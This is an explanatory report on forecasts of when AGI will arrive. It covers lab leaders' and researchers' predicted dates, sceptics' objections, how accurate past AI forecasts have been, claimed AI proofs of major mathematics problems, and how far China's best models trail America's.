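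He later gave a date for something narrower, an automated AI researcher. In October 2025 he said that having one by March 2028 was an "internal goal" at OpenAI and warned that the company might miss it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A goal isn't a forecast, because a company can sensibly aim for a date that it thinks it will probably miss.

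Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, gave the most recent forecast of the three. In October 2026 he told *WSJ. Magazine* that AGI is two to three years away, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* puts at 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he illustrates it with what he calls the Einstein Test. In Free Press Journal's version, developers train an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes an AI with the knowledge of 1901 trying to make Einstein's 1905 discoveries. Hardly any human could pass either version, so an AI could do most office jobs and still fail.

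The earliest dates now come from people outside company management. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on November 19 that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. Several well-known researchers had said similar things that month, after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within a year companies will build AI "much better than humans at almost everything". *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel, the interviewer, put Christiano's estimate at one in three if nobody slows down.

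One in three is a very high chance for such an event, but it still means Christiano thinks it probably won't happen within the year. His estimate has also changed a lot. When he led the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, in Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

| Who | Date of statement | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|---|
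| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 or 2028 |
| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
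| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About a one-in-three chance within a year |

News coverage often obscures which milestone a date refers to. In October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his AGI date to 2034. But the Irish Examiner gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, and the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously. By the time Voss wrote, Kokotajlo had already moved his forecasts earlier again.

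### How individual forecasts have moved

Few famous people in AI give precise forecasts and then update them. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasters who do, including Metaculus's users and FutureSearch itself. It compares their dates for when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this definition only loosely fits some of the forecasts.

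Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus's users moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. FutureSearch associates the 2026 shift with Anthropic's rapid progress.

Hassabis's public statements follow the same pattern:

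| Date of statement | Time to AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | – | Around 2030, possibly sooner |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 or 2029 |

He told the magazine that he is "updating nearer and nearer", and his predicted date did move nearer in 2026. But it has barely changed over the whole period, as the latest date falls within the range he gave in early 2025. Press reports of some of his other statements conflict, so exactly how his prediction changed is uncertain.

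These swings are a reason to doubt how firmly anyone believes in a particular year. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because they should immediately make any change they can foresee. FutureSearch's author admits he feels he knows which way he will move next. When a group moves one way and then the other within 18 months, its members are probably reacting to the same few product releases, and perhaps to each other.

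### What do sceptics think is missing?

The most common technical objection is that language models don't automatically learn from experience, because their parameters stay fixed after training. A person in a new job keeps improving for years, whereas Voss notes that current models plateau fairly quickly on a given task.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks language models mostly retrieve and recombine what they have seen, and struggle with unfamiliar tasks that require real abstraction. In 2024 he argued that the industry's focus on them had set back AGI by five to ten years. Gary Marcus thinks language models lack reasoning, reliability and common sense, and in January 2025 he cited their failure at basic fact-checking. He would combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. He calls claims of imminent AGI "marketing" by people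 who don't know the original definitions or are deliberately lowering the bar.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that progress on narrow tasks doesn't amount to general intelligence. She says human thinking is closely tied to emotion, a sense of self and a working model of the world. The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means. Most AGI forecasts are about the work a machine can do, which it could do without feeling anything.

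Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027, because each generation of Nvidia's chips gains less performance for the extra power and chip area it uses. The move from Ampere to Hopper chips tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, so performance per watt rose by about 76%. The move from Hopper to Blackwell multiplied performance by 2.5, again for 1.7 times the power, so performance per watt rose by only about 47%, and the chip area doubled. Some of the improvement also came from calculating with less precise numbers, which can't continue indefinitely. Dettmers adds that AGI would have to handle the physical world, and that collecting the data to train robots is very expensive.

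Many researchers share at least the sceptics' general doubt. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Voss, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

That result came from a question about methods, so it does not show that AGI is far away, although people often read it that way. A researcher could think that scaling will fail and still expect somebody to find a better method by 2030. Some of those in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 seem to hold both views.

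Hassabis agrees with much of the sceptics' list. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reasoning as problems that researchers still have to solve, and he also considers greater consistency essential. He and Marcus therefore disagree more about how soon these problems will be solved than about what today's models can't do. Neither has a tested way of estimating how long the necessary discoveries will take.

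### Which objections have 2026's results weakened?

Chollet's claim about unfamiliar tasks has weakened the most, because of a result on his own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its unfamiliar games, and a system that could only retrieve what it had seen should not have managed that. But Chollet's definition of AGI also requires inventions and real-world breakthroughs, which small games don't test.

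Astra's higher score of 99.9%, with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, suggests that better memory can partly make up for a fixed model's inability to keep learning. Nobody knows whether this works over months of a job. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists a memory bottleneck that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for" as a possible cause of delay.

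It is also harder now to argue that language models can't reason. Mother Jones describes the best models as superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics. In November, one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but the proof has not yet been accepted. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. Models that solve very hard problems still make basic logical mistakes and state wrong answers with confidence, and most jobs have no proof checker to catch these errors.

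Dettmers's deadline has not passed, but so far METR's findings are evidence against his prediction, because progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. Models could therefore keep improving quickly even if chips improve more slowly, at least until a shortage of compute also holds back experiments.

Marcus's observation about the pace of progress is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that Astra set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index but stayed on the existing trend. OpenAI research published in November supports him. Mother Jones reports that the company used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in the rate at which its models are improving. Many of its staff still find AI valuable enough to use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

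### Do company leaders know something, or are they selling something?

Company leaders see models months before anyone else. Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only in data that include its unreleased models. Outsiders also underestimated the acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but Anthropic reported a factor of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's later estimate was closer to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz concludes that people should have believed the insiders earlier.

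That is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI's insiders also have private information, but it led them to a much more modest conclusion than Anthropic's insiders reached. The evidence METR found most informative is still secret. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, although she works at METR and had not seen the full version.

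Leaders also have a motive to promise AGI soon, because it helps them raise money and hire. 80,000 Hours takes this motive seriously but doesn't dismiss their views, and guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, "maybe only by a few years". Hassabis has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public pay attention.

Hassabis and Amodei, however, both moved their dates later during 2025, while their companies were competing hard for investment, which should be rare if the dates were only marketing. Cotra also reports that Anthropic, in the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, though they also tend to list every risk they can think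 of.

Incentives explain even less about the forecasts of 2027. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, Cotra works for a nonprofit that takes no money from AI labs, and Christiano wants companies to pause work on more capable models. None of them is promoting a product. Sceptics also have interests. Marcus, for example, has long argued for a different approach and would gain standing if the industry adopted it.

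Selection probably matters more than money, and it leaves both AI companies and AI safety groups with few doubters. People in the two groups also know each other. Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Agreement on a date among ten people in this circle is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

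Joining an AI company may itself change a person's views. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from about 2029 to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in late 2022, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. He may have learned from what he saw there or absorbed his colleagues' opinions. But ChatGPT came out at about the same time and changed many outsiders' minds too, so his case doesn't show which of these changed his forecast.

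### Does success in AI research spread to everything else?

Even with the same data, forecasters would still disagree about what happens after AI automates AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect other abilities to follow quickly. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people who expect later dates have always disputed this step. Becoming excellent at medicine or management may require data from those fields, which an AI that is better at AI research can't necessarily produce. METR studied only AI research, so its report shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expects progress to stall after that research is automated.

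Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Cotra reasons that if AI alone has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more. Since better algorithms account for only part of progress, she assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. She treats labor and compute for experiments as equally important in finding them:

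speed of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experimental compute)

If experimental compute follows its old trend, doubling the speed takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that AI now multiplies Anthropic's research labor by about ten. If the effect keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

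Tadepalli thinks that extra compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If a company has twice the experimental compute that its old trend would have given it, then by Cotra's formula it needs only twice the labor to double its speed, not four times. AI would then have contributed much less to the acceleration, and there would be less to compound.

Even AI that can do most jobs would take time to change the economy. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates a "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Adding his two medians gives a rough date of 2044 for AI doing half of all knowledge work. He compares AI to the personal computer, which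 took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs. He expects AI to spread faster because its revenue has grown faster at the same stage.

Someone who judges AI by its effect on the economy could therefore accept Alexander's date for AGI and still sound sceptical in 2034. Patel raised a version of this problem when asking Christiano why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. Two possible answers are that adoption is slow and that AI has improved faster on tests than at the work customers pay for.

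## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much money it would earn. Company leaders have more often named dates that turned out to be too early. Nobody can score the AGI dates yet, and it is unclear how much a good record on shorter forecasts should increase confidence in them.

### How to score a forecast

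A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models:

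| Risk rating | Median chance of a rise | Did it rise? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The three scored forecasts have an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and most of the error comes from the question about weapons.

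For a quantity such as revenue, forecasters can give a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. If they judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges will contain it. In the same survey, 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, contained the result, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue did. All the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, so a single surprise can make many forecasters look overconfident at once.

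A forecast can be scored only if its question has a clear answer. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* names a test, a threshold and a deadline, and the answer was no. The annual State of AI Report (2026) tries to write its predictions the same way, making about ten each year for the following 12 months and grading them itself. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% if a partly right prediction earns half a point. The predictions don't include probabilities, so the hit rate can't show whether they were overconfident.

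One of the nine predictions for the coming year in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) cannot be graded in this way. It reads in full "AGI 2027.", with no definition or test. People could check another prediction on the list, that an agent working for customers will halve its failure rate on unfamiliar tasks within a month while using the same underlying model. The verdict on "AGI 2027" will depend on which definition the graders choose afterwards. Greg Brockman of OpenAI already believes that his company has reached AGI, while a grader using LEAP's definition would want proof that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

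Even well-defined forecasts of AGI take time to check, and any count of errors made today is skewed because long-range forecasts that were too slow are found out first. If AI does something in 2026 that a forecaster expected in 2054, the mistake is visible at once. If another forecaster expects in 2030 something that will take until 2054, nobody will know before 2030. Good Judgment describes a related problem with ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI's forecasts with people's. The questions with known answers are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, and those that need more judgment are still open.

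### Tests and revenue beat most forecasts

The broadest recent review is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and is scoring himself among others, since he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, but he includes his own failures. The table combines his figures with LEAP's time-horizon forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

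| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% from Todd, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
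| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% from most forecasters | 5.7% |

The forecasts of AI's time horizon, the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, became outdated fastest. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would have meant doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. At the faster pace since 2023, the horizon would have reached almost six hours by then. While the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of just over three hours. Todd forecast six hours and thinks that is on track, but METR's tasks may no longer be hard enough to confirm it.

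Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misread low benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. Because the score doubled, the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since.

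Forecasters made similar errors in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above expectations on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. But both experts and superforecasters overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all new technology.

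Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, was too slow because one input was wrong: the rate at which algorithms would improve. A later review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra was about right on spending and on the price of computing power, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

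### The 2054 forecast and the Navier–Stokes proof

The largest apparent miss concerns mathematics. In December 2024, the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, Todd reports. LEAP's median expert was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

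On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem is to determine whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. According to the proof, they can, because a vortex can tighten and spin faster until its speed grows without limit in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked together on the proof. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

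The proof has passed that software check, but independent mathematicians have not fully verified it. Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this statement is the real problem and that the code matches the written argument. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Institute had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it, and Todd thinks formal validation could take several years.

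Other claims have followed. On November 10 a committee of physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the first part of OpenAI's proof on another Millennium problem, about the equations behind particle physics, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The second part is still open. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a separate Navier–Stokes proof.

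Reports differ on how thoroughly anyone has checked these two results. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* said on November 22 that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. Three days later, the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) found that nobody outside the two teams had reported checking whether either formal statement matches the real problem. It also quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof is correct.

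If any one of these complete solutions holds up, AI will have reached the milestone 28 years before the researchers' median date. In the same survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, which does every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2042. They therefore expected AI to solve a great mathematical problem about 12 years after it had overtaken people at ordinary work. Although that order was possible, since people hadn't solved these problems either, it now looks wrong because AI that still can't do most jobs may have solved at least one. The miss is strong evidence that the researchers misjudged which abilities would come first, but weaker evidence that the remaining abilities will arrive soon.

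### Dates that came too early

Company leaders have made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had reached a verdict on five by September. It marks four as missed:

- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
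- the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them

The number of American radiologists instead rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The only correct forecast was that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had predicted this in a bet with Paul Christiano.

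One correct prediction in five is a poor record, but the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims fail more often than careful ones. Some predictions also missed by only a short time. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. That is a company's claim about itself, and it doesn't show that the rest of the software industry had reached 90%.

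Todd thinks leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Stretching Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years by the same factor gives two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. But there is no particular reason to expect a correction based on six-month predictions to work for AGI, which may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

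Sceptics who predicted slow progress in 2025 could also claim success. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Several of the correct predictions were that something would not happen, such as agents becoming reliable. The State of AI Report points out that predicting nothing unusual tends to be accurate but not very informative. Marcus also dismissed a bolder forecast that proved right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent success in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

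Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd reports that they have been right so far. This fits with the unexpectedly high revenue, because $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the American economy. Observer argues that AI is already displacing entry-level workers, and cites unemployment of 5.7% among recent graduates in late 2025, against 4.4% for all workers. But these rates alone can't show how much of the gap AI caused. The forecast also does little to show which AGI timeline is right, because people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 could both have predicted a normal economy in 2026.

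### How closely has the world followed *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project has twice graded its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. For each measurable prediction, the group estimates how fast real progress has been relative to the scenario. For example, in the scenario, leading companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

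AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Performance on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, well behind the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 66% as fast as the group's first published graph predicted, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 104% as fast as a corrected version predicted.

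The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75%, but seven of them are about compute. The group prefers to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may reflect faster progress. Todd notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion by September, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had given its leading company. But the group also changed what it was grading and dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow. Comparing the two estimates therefore doesn't reliably show how much progress sped up.

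The scenario's descriptions of events held up well for 2025, when it predicted that agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to find widespread use. Its descriptions were less accurate for mid-2026. The scenario has the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects by then, but the group hasn't heard of a merger and thinks it would have if one had happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much the American public would worry about AI.

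If events unfold at 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, AI would replace an AI company's programmers in mid-2027. At 60%, this would happen in early 2028. These rough estimates assume that the later part of the scenario is as accurate as the earlier part, which mostly extended existing trends. People who reject *AI 2027* usually object to the later part, in which automated research sets off a rapid acceleration, and the grades for 2025 and early 2026 barely test that.

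### Does a good record support anyone's AGI date?

As a group, respondents to the 2025 survey analyzed by Epoch AI predicted benchmark scores well but were less accurate about AI's effects in the wider world. They also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence, so the analysis can directly test whether people who expect AGI soon are better at predicting the next year's benchmark scores. If they are, that would be a reason to trust their dates.

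| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
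| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low.

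Epoch AI then compared the people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores but was no more accurate. Its accuracy score averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the second group, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

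The test covers only one year, and few real sceptics took part. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of those with later dates still expected it in the 2030s. The result therefore can't show whether LEAP's experts, whose median for AGI is 2050, are better or worse forecasters than people who say 2028. LEAP's panelists gave forecasts for FrontierMath in 2026 that were much too low, whereas the survey's respondents were almost exactly right for 2025. That suggests that people who follow AI closely predict benchmarks better, but the questions covered different years, and 2026 may have been harder to predict.

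Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores would not settle the main disagreement, because people with the same benchmark forecasts can hold very different views of AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores indicate about progress toward AGI.

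Forecasters who expected AGI late because they thought AI would improve slowly on tests should now move their dates earlier, since AI improved faster than they expected. Those who expected it late because they consider tests a poor guide to real work have much less reason to move. The best evidence against their view is AI revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. This suggests that customers are finding AI useful sooner than even optimistic respondents predicted.

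## How far are China's best models behind America's?

China's best AI models are roughly six months behind America's. Testers can already check this gap, unlike predicted dates for AGI, but published estimates for 2026 still range from "effectively closed" to eight months. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the gap, and the smallest estimates are based on arithmetic that means very little.

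### Points and months

Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) show how differently a gap in points and a lag in months behave. The lag here runs from the last day when America's best model scored no higher than China's best model on the date shown. In April 2026 each country released a new top model within three days:

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points | Lag |
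|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19 | GLM-5.1: 149.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 157.7 | 7.8 | 5 months |
| April 20 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 157.7 | 6.1 | 5 months |
| April 23 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 | 7.8 | 5 months |

The gap in points shrank when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, then returned to its old size when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The lag in time didn't change after either release. A new American model can't change it, because the lag depends on when earlier American models passed the Chinese level.

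Kimi K2.6 didn't shorten the lag because it hadn't matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had raised the American record from about 150 to 153.5 on November 18, 2025. GLM-5.1 was level with the old record and Kimi K2.6 was above it, but both scored below the new one. Both models' lag was therefore the time since November 18, and it would keep growing until a Chinese model matched Gemini 3 Pro.

Some evaluators instead count from the release of the American model that the Chinese one most resembles. For Kimi K2.6 that would be GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out more than eight months earlier, in August 2025. The same scores can therefore give a lag of five months or eight, because the highest American score barely rose between August and November 2025.

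### Epoch AI's lag

Epoch AI found that China's best models lagged America's by an average of seven months on its index from 2023 to December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. American companies made every model that held the top score in this period.

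When that analysis ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. Applying the same rule to the scores Epoch AI published in 2026 gives an average lag of about six months for January to May, ranging from around four and a half months to almost eight.

Small changes in scores can change the estimated lag a lot. Using the scores in Epoch AI's first analysis, China was eight and a half months behind on December 31, 2025. Using the later scores, it was less than five months behind on that date. The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI raised its score for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, from 144.6 to 146.5, which was enough to count as level with o3. That revision was within the original margin of error, which ran from 141 to 147. The average lag over many months is therefore more reliable than the lag on any one day.

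More recent statements are consistent with the average. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put China's best models six and a half months behind America's across dozens of tests. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind.

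### Arena and Stanford's 2.7%

The best-known evidence that the gap has almost disappeared comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The Index called the gap "effectively closed", as quoted in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

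The scores behind this figure come from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings that work like the Elo ratings of chess players. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, which is how often one side should beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Here *A* and *B* are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger side odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

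Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. With a 39-point difference, users would prefer Claude's answer in 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56).

Stanford's 2.7% appears to be the 39 points divided by 1,464. That ratio means little, because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the formula would predict the same votes, but the American lead would become 8.4%.

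The 2.7% also can't be compared with older figures to show how much the gap has shrunk. The Next Web describes a collapse from a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those figures came from subtracting benchmark scores, while the 2.7% comes from dividing Elo ratings.

The 56% does support the narrower claim that, on the requests Arena's users make, the best Chinese model was nearly as good as the best American one in March. Models from the two countries have also traded first place several times since February 2025. Many everyday requests are probably easy enough for both models, so the gap could be larger on difficult work.

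Arena's ranking for a particular skill can also differ from its general one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding (the visible parts of websites and apps) and beat Claude Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests of American and Chinese models. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

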